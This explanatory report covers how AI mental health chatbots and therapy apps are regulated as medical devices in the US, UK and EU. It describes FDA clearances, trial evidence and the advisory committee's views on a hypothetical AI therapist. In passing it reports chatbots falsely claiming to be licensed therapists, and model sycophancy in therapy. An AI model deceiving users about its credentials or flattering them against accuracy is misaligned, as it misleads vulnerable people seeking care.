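# Regulating AI mental health tools as medical devices: the US, UK and EU rules and the state laws on AI therapy

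## AI mental health tools and what makes software a medical device

AI mental health tools are programs that offer emotional support, deliver something like therapy, or help clinicians assess and treat patients. Most are not medical devices in law, but some are, and their makers must meet safety and evidence rules and often need a regulator's permission before selling them. Whether a tool is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to be used for, and much less on how the software works, so the makers of two apps that hold nearly the same conversation can have quite different legal duties.

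The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a background paper for the agency's outside advisers, put the number of mental health apps on the market in the tens of thousands. By November 2025, the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

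### The kinds of product

The oldest kind is the scripted chatbot. People write all its replies in advance, and the software picks one using fixed rules or a classifier, a program that sorts each message into a category such as "trouble sleeping". Woebot was the best-known example. Its maker launched it on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app that June (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The company had already been trying out generative AI. Campellone (2025) and co-authors at Woebot Health tested it in a randomised trial and saw a chance to use it to build "more engaging and personalized" tools.

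Therapy chatbots are chatbots built to deliver therapy or mental health support, whatever their legal status. Newer ones, such as Slingshot AI's Ash, run on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and generate each reply afresh. Thomas Hull, a psychologist who spoke about Slingshot AI's work at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, described Ash as a consumer app for people with stress and relationship problems, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

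A companion chatbot such as Replika instead offers a relationship with an artificial friend or partner that the user keeps coming back to. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are not built for mental health, but they probably handle more conversations about mental health than the specialised products do, because so many people already use them. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, compared with 3% for Character.ai, a popular companion app.

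Other tools are for clinicians. The company Kintsugi developed software that screens a patient's voice for signs of depression and anxiety during a routine conversation. AI scribes, which draft a clinician's notes, look more like office software, but Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA meeting that they may move towards diagnosis.

### Why a language model is harder to test than a script

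A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it estimates how likely each possible next piece is, given the conversation so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same message can produce different replies.

A clinician can read every line of a scripted chatbot before release, so testers only need to check that the chatbot picks the right line for each message. Nobody can review all of a language model's replies in advance, because the model generates them in response to each message. Testers have to run a sample of conversations and infer the rest, and samples often miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a million real conversations would contain about a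 hundred such replies.

In its paper, the FDA calls this open-endedness "unbounded outputs". It adds that a product may depend on an underlying model that is not itself a medical device and that changes quickly, so people may be using a version that no one has tested. The hazards it lists include invented facts, missing medical information and accuracy that declines over time. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist who spoke at the advisory meeting, pointed to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. This seems especially awkward in therapy, where part of the work is to question what a patient believes.

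Scripted tools, though, miss the point when someone discloses something the script doesn't cover, and people give up on tools like that. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told the FDA meeting that digital mental health tools often fail because of poor engagement. To address this, his team built Therabot, a therapy chatbot that generates its replies. Early versions, trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective responses, so experts wrote new training conversations by hand. Such careful training can make bad replies rarer, but it can't give a regulator a complete list of replies to review.

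### How many people use AI for support

Part of the demand for AI mental health tools comes from people who get no other care. In 2024, 61.5 million US adults had a mental illness, and 52.1% of them received any mental health treatment that year, leaving more than 29 million untreated, according to the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2025).

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional support or mental health advice vary a good deal, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in the questions. In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew, and 10% said they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice". The health policy organisation KFF (2026) began surveying 1,343 US adults the day after that survey closed, and 16% had sought information or advice about their mental health from AI in the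 past year. The surveys were too close together for growth in use to explain the gap. KFF's question also included people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns with AI as if with a companion, the share was 9%, very close to Pew's figure. So roughly one US adult in ten confides in AI, and a somewhat larger group uses it to look up mental health information.

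The two best surveys of young people differ in a similar way. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had ever used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice". RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found a higher figure, 19.2%, among 1,009 people surveyed in November 2025. RAND's sample was aged 12 to 21, with more use among those over 18, and its question was easier to say yes to because it asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A similar RAND survey had found 13.1% a year earlier, and this rise is more informative than the gap between the two 2025 surveys. By November 2025, about as many of RAND's respondents reported using AI in this way as reported receiving professional counselling (19.8%).

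British figures are higher but cover more kinds of use. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults and reports that 31% of those who regularly use language models use them for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions.

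Use of AI for mental health support rises to some extent with need. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study which found that almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help, compared with nearly a third of adult users overall. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Of all those who had used it for this purpose, 42% went on to see a mental health professional.

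### The same code, two legal answers

Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to be used for, which US law calls the intended use and UK and EU law call the intended purpose. In US law, a device includes any article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded some software from that definition, including functions that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to a disease or condition.

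An app might prompt its user every evening to write down a worry, lead them through a breathing exercise, and then help them look for a less gloomy interpretation of the same facts. If its maker advertises it as a way to unwind and build better evening habits, it is probably a wellness product, meaning one that supports general health and does not diagnose or treat a condition. The same app becomes a medical device if the maker rewrites the app-store page to say that it treats generalised anxiety disorder, even if the code stays the same.

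Much real marketing falls between these two, in phrases like "helps with anxious feelings", and the FDA has a separate policy on low-risk wellness claims. A disclaimer does not always settle the matter, because the FDA can infer intended use from a product's design and how it is distributed as well as from the company's words. If the evening app opened with a clinical questionnaire for depression and chose its exercises by the score, that would count as evidence of a medical purpose regardless of the slogan.

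Regulating products by their makers' claims makes sense because a law that covered everything with a possible effect on mental health would cover far too much, including the diaries, novels and long walks that help some people through depression. A claim to treat an illness is also what leads a sick person to rely on a product, perhaps instead of seeing a doctor.

People in crisis may use an app that its maker intended only for wellness. Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the wellness chatbot company Yara AI, shut the product down in 2025. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quoted a post in which he wrote that AI becomes dangerous, not merely inadequate, once someone in crisis reaches out. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, similarly told the FDA meeting that wellness tools and mental health devices overlap, and that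 a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to an emergency. Hull, speaking for the wellness side, answered that Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose and that they should pair it with professional care, and that existing FDA rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk products. Zuckerman doubted that people who use an app to avoid professional care would heed such a warning.

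### Device classes, review and monitoring

The US sorts medical devices into three risk classes, which determine how much review a device needs before sale. Makers of Class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, must follow general rules such as registering with the FDA, but they can usually sell without review. Makers of Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, typically seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, they typically seek De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. The FDA can attach special controls to a type of device, such as requiring clinical data or particular warnings on the label. Class III devices carry the highest risk and generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness independently of any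 earlier product.

Great Britain and the EU use four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). An independent organisation, called an approved body in Great Britain and a notified body in the EU, checks most devices above the lowest class.

Before a device is sold, reviewers assess whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated group of patients. Many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so trials usually compare the device with a sham, such as an app that looks the same and takes as much time but leaves out the therapeutic part.

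Postmarket monitoring tracks a product's safety and performance after it goes on sale, to catch problems the trials missed. US manufacturers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but reporting is voluntary for patients and clinicians. This system might not work well for chatbots. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who had used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it. If users of an authorised therapy chatbot were as private, voluntary reports would miss many problems.

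### Four kinds of law

Device law regulates the product, but three other bodies of law can apply to the same chatbot. AI law (here, mainly the EU's AI Act) regulates AI systems whether or not they have a medical purpose. Professional licensing law regulates who may offer therapy and who may use a title such as "psychologist". Legislators wrote these licensing laws for people, but some US states have now extended them to AI. Consumer protection law regulates the seller's conduct, especially whether a company misleads its customers.

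William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin told the FDA meeting that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Such a claim can raise issues under four kinds of law. Under consumer protection law, the issue is whether the company deceived the user. Under licensing law, it is whether someone is offering therapy, or using a protected title, without a licence. Under AI law, the company may have failed in a duty to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. Under medical device law, a regulator could treat the claim as evidence that the maker intends the product to treat illness, in which case the product should have complied with the device rules before anyone used it.

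## Software treatments the FDA has authorised

A company generally has to give the FDA evidence that its software works before selling it as a treatment for a psychiatric illness in the United States. A handful of companies have done so. The agency publishes a summary of the evidence behind each 510(k) clearance, usually written by the company, so outsiders can see fairly precisely how much evidence was enough.

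### Three routes to market

In 2017, the FDA authorised its first software treatment, Pear Therapeutics' app reSET. The app gave adults with substance use disorders lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Pear used the De Novo route because nothing comparable was on the market. A De Novo decision creates a new device type with its own regulation, so companies with similar products can then use the 510(k) route, naming an earlier device as their "predicate".

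A series of such comparisons can link apps for different conditions. Otsuka named reSET, an app for drug use, as the predicate for its depression app, Rejoyn. Click Therapeutics then named Rejoyn as the predicate for its schizophrenia app, Motivista, which reached the market by this route. The equivalence mostly concerns the kind of product (behavioural therapy that a clinician prescribes and a phone delivers), and each company still had to supply its own clinical data.

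None of these apps needed premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. The Flow FL-100, a headset that treats depression by passing a weak electric current through the scalp, did need it. Patients may use the headset as their only treatment, which the behavioural apps' labels rule out. Despite the stricter route, the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the headset still describes "a moderate level of uncertainty of benefit", partly because of unblinding, when participants work out whether they have the real treatment.

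### The rule for behavioural therapy apps

The regulation that followed from reSET, 21 CFR 882.5801, defines a device type named "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". The type covers prescription-only software that delivers a computerised version of therapy for a specific condition, alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, reproduces the regulation's text. At least eight products now belong to this type.

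The special controls require clinical data showing that the therapy is a validated treatment for the disorder and that the app's version of it also works. The company must also document its software in detail, analyse the hazards and show that the program "effectively implements the behavioral therapy model". Labels must warn that the device is not a stand-alone therapy and does not replace medication. The rule sets no minimum benefit and does not require a study after launch, although the general duty to report adverse events still applies.

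In the talk *FDA Perspective*, Scott (2025), the FDA official responsible for these clearances, matched the controls to three risks: ineffective treatment while a patient gets worse, software failures that delay access, and incorrect use of the app. A digital workbook would have roughly the same risks. Harmful advice is not on the list, presumably because people write and check the content before release.

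### Rejoyn

Rejoyn is a six-week course for people with major depressive disorder. The FDA (2024) cleared it on 30 March 2024 after a submission by Otsuka. Users complete 18 sessions of the Emotional Faces Memory Task, in which they look at a series of faces and try to remember whether each expression matches one from a few faces earlier. They also get 18 short CBT lessons, and text messages that reinforce the lessons and prompt them to keep going.

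The FDA cleared Rejoyn only for adults aged 22 and over who have major depressive disorder and already take an antidepressant. It is intended to reduce symptoms as an "adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care". Rejoyn does not track how the patient is doing and cannot alert the prescriber, so a person has to notice if the depression worsens.

Otsuka tested Rejoyn in a remote trial called Mirai, which randomly assigned 386 adults to the app or a sham. The sham's memory exercise took the same time and attention but used shapes instead of faces, and the sham contained no CBT. Participants did not know which app the researchers expected to work. Investigators followed up with people who missed sessions, and 88% of participants in each group completed at least 12 of the 18 sessions. Without those reminders, ordinary patients may well complete fewer.

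The main measure was the change after six weeks on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 60. Participants started at about 28. Under Otsuka's protocol, the main analysis covered the 354 people who did at least one session and had at least one later assessment. Their scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham, a difference of 1.78. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two apps worked equally well, was 0.0568. It had to be below 0.049, so the trial missed its main target.

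Otsuka also analysed all 386 people, using statistical estimates to fill in missing scores, and found a difference of 2.12 points (p = 0.0211). Including everyone is often sounder, because leaving people out can bias the comparison, but a second analysis is less convincing when the planned one has failed.

But the two estimates are close, and the size of the benefit probably matters more than which side of the threshold it falls on. The sham group improved by about seven points, and the Rejoyn group improved by about two points more. Among all 386 participants, 30.4% of the Rejoyn group at least halved their score, compared with 20.2% of the sham group, or about one extra person in ten. Remission rates were 18.2% and 13.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

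Rejoyn did better on other measures. On the PHQ-9, a questionnaire in which patients rate their own depression from 0 to 27, Rejoyn users improved by 1.78 points more than the sham group (p = 0.0012). Clinicians' ratings of overall severity also favoured Rejoyn. Otsuka did not adjust these results for the number of comparisons it made, which raises the chance that some are flukes, though the PHQ-9 result would remain significant after a fairly strict correction.

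Rejoyn's advantage over the sham group seems to have faded after the course ended. By week 10, the gap on the main scale in the planned analysis had narrowed to 1.03 points. Otsuka describes the effect as persisting, and Rejoyn users did keep improving, but the sham group was catching up.

The sham also seems to have had no counterpart to Rejoyn's lessons. Click Therapeutics, which developed Rejoyn with Otsuka, says the sham matched the treatment in time, attention and participants' expectations. In its summary, Otsuka claims a match in time and attention only for the memory exercise. The trial therefore cannot show whether the faces, the lessons or just having more to do produced the benefit.

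The best argument for clearing Rejoyn is probably its safety. Investigators attributed no adverse events to it, and clinically important suicidality during treatment was slightly less common with Rejoyn than with the sham (3.2% versus 4.8%). A small, somewhat uncertain benefit may be worth having if the app does no harm and the patient keeps taking medication and seeing a clinician, but it would be a much weaker reason to offer the app instead of care.

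### DaylightRx, SleepioRx and Motivista

Big Health sells DaylightRx, a CBT app for generalised anxiety disorder. The FDA (2024) cleared it in August 2024 based on a trial in 351 adults, half of whom got educational material about anxiety instead of the app. After ten weeks, average scores on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire had fallen from 15.6 to 7.9 with the app and from 16.1 to 11.7 with the material. The adjusted difference was 3.58 points, a large effect. Big Health also reported "remission" in 71% of the app group and 35% of the comparison group, but it included anyone assessors rated as much improved, which many researchers would call a response rather than remission.

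Daylight's effect looks far larger than Rejoyn's, but part of the reason may be the comparison. Daylight was compared with reading about anxiety, which took less time and is easier to tell apart from an interactive therapy app than one memory game is from another. People who know or suspect that they have the lesser treatment tend to report less improvement.

The FDA cleared the Daylight app only as an adjunct to usual care, a restriction that comes from the device type. The trial mostly tested the app in people who were getting little care. Of the participants, 24% took prescription medication for anxiety, and 4% had seen a treatment provider about it in the previous three weeks. Investigators judged that the app had probably worsened one person's panic attacks and possibly contributed to thoughts of death or suicide in three people.

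SleepioRx, also from Big Health, treats chronic insomnia. The company compared it with advice on sleep habits in 336 adults. After ten weeks, the app's users had improved by 2.37 points more on a 28-point insomnia scale and spent about nine fewer minutes awake during the night. Time taken to fall asleep, the third main measure, improved by a similar amount, but this result was less certain because the 99% confidence interval just included no difference. Insomnia scores at ten weeks were missing for 30 of the 168 people in the SleepioRx group and 12 of the 168 in the comparison group, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

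Click's Motivista is for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation and withdrawal from other people. The FDA cleared it on 30 July 2026 (FDA, 2026), and Click announced the decision in October. No product had previously had FDA authorisation specifically for these symptoms (Kuntz, 2026). The app leads patients through 44 lessons and 17 goals over 16 weeks while they keep taking antipsychotic medication.

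Click's evidence is clearer than Otsuka's. Click randomly assigned 457 people to Motivista or a control app, and the planned analysis found a statistically significant benefit, with symptoms falling by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control (p = 0.0003). Control users opened their app on more days than Motivista users did, so they evidently found it believable. The effect was modest, at 2.6 points on a 36-point scale. Click also measured social functioning and patients' own impressions of their progress, but the summary on the FDA's website gives no results for either.

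One Motivista user had two brief psychotic episodes. The investigator considered them possibly related to the app, but Click did not. Only four participants were aged 18 to 21, so Click supported clearance for that age group partly with evidence that schizophrenia responds similarly to treatment in adolescents and older adults.

| App | Condition | People in trial | Comparison | Extra improvement on a main scale |
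|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoyn | Major depression | 386 | Sham memory game | 1.8 points of 60 (missed threshold) |
| DaylightRx | Generalised anxiety | 351 | Education about anxiety | 3.6 points of 21 |
| SleepioRx | Chronic insomnia | 336 | Education about sleep | 2.4 points of 28 |
| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia | 457 | Control app | 2.6 points of 36 |

### Fixed content and the FDA's list of AI devices

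Each of the four apps treats a single condition, needs a prescription, supplements other care and delivers set exercises and lessons. SleepioRx adjusts its programme to the user's sleep diary and Motivista adapts its goals, but neither company's summary describes software that composes new therapy during use. Under a separate regulation, the FDA has also authorised EndeavorOTC, an over-the-counter software treatment for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

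In its November 2025 paper, the FDA counts autism among mental illnesses and treats autism diagnosis aids as digital mental health devices. By those definitions, the agency was too sweeping when it wrote in the same paper that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorised was for mental health. Slides the FDA (2025) presented on the day of its advisory meeting list two such aids, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. Open Minds' *FDA Authorizes Marketing Of Cognoa ASD Diagnostic Aid For Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes Canvas Dx, under its earlier name, as "machine learning-based software".

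So the FDA had authorised AI that helps clinicians diagnose a condition it classes as a mental illness, but no AI that treats one. The agency's public list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), but a device missing from it may still use AI. The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, so it could miss a device whose maker described it in other words.

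### Getting paid

Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 despite having three authorised apps, for substance use, opioid use and insomnia. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers, who could refuse to pay even when doctors prescribed the products. Click was one of four bidders that won Pear's assets, according to MobiHealthNews' *Otsuka, Click Therapeutics get FDA clearance for prescription digital therapeutic*.

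Woebot's maker gave up earlier in the process. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT in 2025 that the company closed the app largely because meeting the FDA's requirements was costly and difficult. She added that the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate the language models the company wanted to use. A scripted chatbot for one condition could, in principle, have fitted the existing device type, so her complaint is stronger for the generative product Woebot hoped to build next.

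Payment has become somewhat easier to get since Pear failed. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has set codes and rates for digital mental health treatment. The codes took effect in January 2025. Clinicians bill G0552 for supplying an FDA-cleared behavioural therapy device and getting the patient started, and G0553 and G0554 for time spent managing the treatment each month. Medicare's regional contractors set the price of the device itself, so companies have no single national price to plan around.

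These codes give companies a reason to seek clearance even if they can already sell a similar product without it. Big Health, for example, was selling a wellness version of Sleepio to employers when the prescription version received clearance, as STAT (2024) reported. It had also offered the original Daylight app for worry and anxiety since 2019. Its chief executive, Yael Berman, said that clearance and the new codes would "for the first time motivate" American clinicians to prescribe such treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears Big Health's digital insomnia therapeutic* (2024).

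Medicare coverage will not be enough for every product. In Click's trial, 80% of participants were unemployed and 64% had incomes below $25,000, so many of the likely patients depend on Medicaid, the state-run insurance for people on low incomes. Kuntz quotes Click's chief commercial officer urging state Medicaid programmes to cover Motivista. Boehringer Ingelheim, the drug company that co-developed it, had already returned the commercial rights to Click after the trial succeeded, but promised to help fund the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026).

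### Too slow, or too lenient?

The FDA's review does not look like the main source of delay. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the time from submission to decision was seven and a half months for Motivista, about nine for SleepioRx and eleven for Rejoyn. Running the trial takes more work. Click screened 1,205 people to find its 457 participants, each of whom took part for up to 22 weeks.

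This is manageable for makers of apps with written lessons, because the lessons will change little by the end of the trial. But if a company builds on someone else's language model, the supplier may replace the model before the trial finishes. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make specified updates without a new submission, but the database lists no such plan for Rejoyn, SleepioRx or Motivista. These products therefore offer AI developers little precedent to follow.

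A therapy chatbot that people use on their own, for whatever is troubling them, would not fit this device type. Its maker would probably need a De Novo decision, and would bear the cost of setting a precedent that competitors could use. Pear's history is discouraging, because its work made clearance easier for companies that outlasted it. Rejoyn's predicate was Pear's reSET, and both of Big Health's apps relied on Pear's insomnia app, Somryst.

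The argument that the FDA is lenient rests mainly on Rejoyn. The FDA cleared it even though its trial missed the main target and showed a benefit of about two points on a 60-point scale, and the rule requires no later study to check whether that benefit holds up in ordinary use. Defenders can reply that many antidepressants also beat placebo by only a modest margin and have more side effects. They can add that a company must run a controlled trial to get clearance, which most makers of wellness apps never do.

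Both complaints have some force, because a good trial is expensive to run and the FDA will then accept a small benefit. Dropping the trial requirement for AI products would be hard to justify, especially as Dartmouth's team has already tested Therabot in a randomised trial. There is a stronger case for changing how the FDA handles updates, so that a company does not have to start again whenever its model changes. The safety requirements would need to be stricter at the same time, because a chatbot can fail to recognise a suicidal user or give dangerous advice, and the current rule for behavioural therapy apps has no special control for either.

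## The FDA's plans for AI therapists and generative AI devices

The FDA has not authorised any chatbot that treats a mental illness by composing its own replies. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, written for the app company Veisund, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of AI devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

The FDA has twice asked outsiders how it should judge generative AI devices. In November 2025, it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical AI therapist. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI in all types of medical devices. Neither step is binding, but together they are the best indication so far of what the maker of a therapy chatbot might have to prove.

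### An imaginary AI therapist

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met online on 6 November 2025. The FDA's background paper, *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), described growing demand for "AI therapists" and asked for advice on both products that a clinician oversees and products that work alone. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not cover broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's minutes. The committee's advice therefore applies to products whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat mental illness, not to ChatGPT, which far more people use.

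The FDA first asked about a hypothetical language-model chatbot that clinicians would prescribe to adults with major depressive disorder who are not in therapy. The behavioural therapy apps the agency has cleared supplement outpatient treatment, but patients using this chatbot would have no human therapist.

Members thought it could shorten waits and reach people who now get no care. They worried most that it would miss or misread a sign that a patient was in danger. They also worried about invented advice, loss of privacy, patients coming to depend on the chatbot, and bias "magnified at scale". A chatbot's blind spot could affect everyone who uses it, not just one therapist's patients.

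Some of the evidence members wanted would be familiar to the makers of Rejoyn and Motivista, such as a comparison with something better than a waiting list. Members also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, and to measure how well patients function in daily life as well as their scores on questionnaires like the PHQ-9. More unusually, they asked for false-negative rates on safety events, meaning the share of real emergencies that the chatbot fails to flag. A company can calculate this rate only if someone else reads the conversations and decides which were emergencies. Members suggested testing in steps, starting with a clinician overseeing the chatbot.

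After launch, they wanted the company to watch for declining performance and overuse, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. They also wanted safeguards against "scope creep", where a product gradually takes on problems nobody has tested it for. The label would have to say that the user is talking to AI and explain what the product is for, what happens in an emergency, what it costs and how the company handles personal data. It would also warn against excessive use.

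### Removing the clinician

The FDA then asked members to imagine the chatbot being sold over the counter to people already diagnosed with major depression. Members would consider this only for mild depression. They wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, long-term safety data, and a reliable way to verify the diagnosis and exclude people without one. An app store can't easily check a diagnosis, so this condition would bring back some of the gatekeeping that over-the-counter sale is supposed to remove.

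In the next version, the chatbot would diagnose depression as well as treat it, with no clinician involved. Members agreed that current AI could not reliably judge severity, detect suicidality or rule out other explanations. An underactive thyroid can look like depression, as can the low phase of bipolar disorder, which often needs different treatment. Members asked for close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive randomised trials. They also wanted the chatbot to stop, or hand over to a person, when it was uncertain or the risk was high.

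The last version would diagnose and treat several "sadness-related" conditions, and members thought it was the riskiest. Among other things, they wanted validated biomarkers, which are measurable physical signs of an illness. Kintsugi's voice-screening software is an attempt to find one, but Rebecca Haigler of the health policy firm Healthsperien told the same meeting that mental health lacks clear biomarkers. If the FDA required them, such products could stay off the market for years.

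By contrast, Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project at Dartmouth, urged the FDA not to adopt rigid rules for single diagnoses or require prescriptions, partly because many patients have more than one disorder. Someone who is depressed, anxious and drinking too much will probably bring up all three, even if the device is labelled for only one. The committee's caution about diagnosis seems right, but a chatbot authorised only for depression would still need to handle the rest of the conversation safely.

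Finally, the FDA asked the committee whether its advice on the original prescription product would change for patients aged 21 and under. Members wanted a much higher standard of evidence, including large trials designed with child mental health specialists, as well as continuous oversight by clinicians and strict limits on use. They were very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous version for this group. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen would bar children and adolescents from autonomous AI therapy until companies had proved it safe and effective in adults. However, about a fifth of RAND's respondents aged 12 to 21 already used chatbots for mental health advice, and almost all of those chatbots were products the committee was not discussing.

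### Who should check the chatbot

The speakers disagreed about how far to trust companies. Jacobson thought developers should continuously test their own products while the FDA audits their methods, because models change too quickly for the agency to run the tests. Diana Zuckerman of the research group NCHR doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor such products. She considered the 510(k) route unsuitable and wanted randomised trials for anything that came through the stricter routes. Two speakers from MIT proposed that the FDA require companies to give independent researchers direct access to their models, so they could simulate crises and see how the chatbot responds. This seems a sensible compromise, since it would not depend on the company's honesty or on the FDA having enough staff.

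The two main professional bodies both wanted stronger oversight. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called for modernised rules and a public register of cleared tools, so that people could tell them apart from unreviewed products. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association was more sceptical, saying that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. She wanted restricted access for high-risk uses. Later that month, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) described the existing oversight as "fragmented and often inconsistent" in a letter to the FDA about monitoring AI devices.

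Abrams warned that companies might use FDA authorisation as a defence when injured patients sue them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, whereas 510(k) clearance generally does not. Patients injured by devices that went through the strictest review could therefore have the fewest remedies.

### The Therabot trial

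Therabot is probably the closest real product to the one the FDA imagined. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested it in 210 US adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, *NEJM AI*, 2025). They gave 106 people Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among participants using Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list, and the gap was about the same at eight weeks. The team reported effects of 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, which is a lot for a mental health app.

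Therabot's effects are larger than Rejoyn's, but it was compared with a waiting list, which is much easier to beat than a sham. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from those of attention, hope and having something to do. Those effects can be large, and most of the improvement in the Rejoyn trial also occurred with the sham.

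Jacobson told the FDA's committee that during the Therabot trial, a classifier flagged possible crises and offered users ways to get help, while staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. A company with a million users could not easily monitor messages this closely. The trial therefore supports the kind of supervised first step that the committee recommended, but offers little evidence about the over-the-counter versions.

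The Therabot trial was in any case too small to rule out rare harms. When no one in a group of *n* people has a particular bad outcome, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Even if none of the 106 Therabot users had come to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be nearly 3%.

Whether Trainum was right that no high-quality evidence exists depends on what counts as treatment. The Therabot trial gives fairly good evidence that a carefully built, closely supervised chatbot helps people more than waiting does. To show that the therapy itself works, a trial would need to compare it with something equally engaging, such as a friendly chatbot that uses no therapeutic techniques. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee that expert reviewers should also check whether the chatbot's conversations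 stick to the intended therapy. That check matters more for a language model than for a scripted chatbot, because the language model's therapy can change from one user to the next.

### The first language model in a cleared device

Seven weeks after the meeting, on 23 December 2025, the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to an UpDoc product that uses a language model (record K253281), according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, which sells help with 510(k) applications, has described the product as the first FDA-cleared agent built on a language model.

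The design is cautious because a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions and a clinician supervises, while the language model handles the conversation. Reviewers can check the protocol line by line, much as they would a scripted chatbot.

A therapy chatbot could use part of this design, for example by having fixed rules decide when to alert a clinician. The design would be harder to apply to the therapy itself, because the conversation is the treatment. In most of medicine, a program can choose a dose and then explain it, so engineers can separate the decision from the conversation.

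### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA released its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency also leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches the paper discusses.

The FDA paper leaves a bigger gap for mental health products. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions are devices or which fall under enforcement discretion. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, so many of their makers would want to know this first. The FDA paper's ideas are relevant only once a product counts as a device.

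#### A grid for risk

The FDA suggests scoring each function of a device on two scales. One measures how directive or independent the function is, and it has four main positions:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as calculating a risk of heart disease
- directing action, such as pressing someone to seek emergency care
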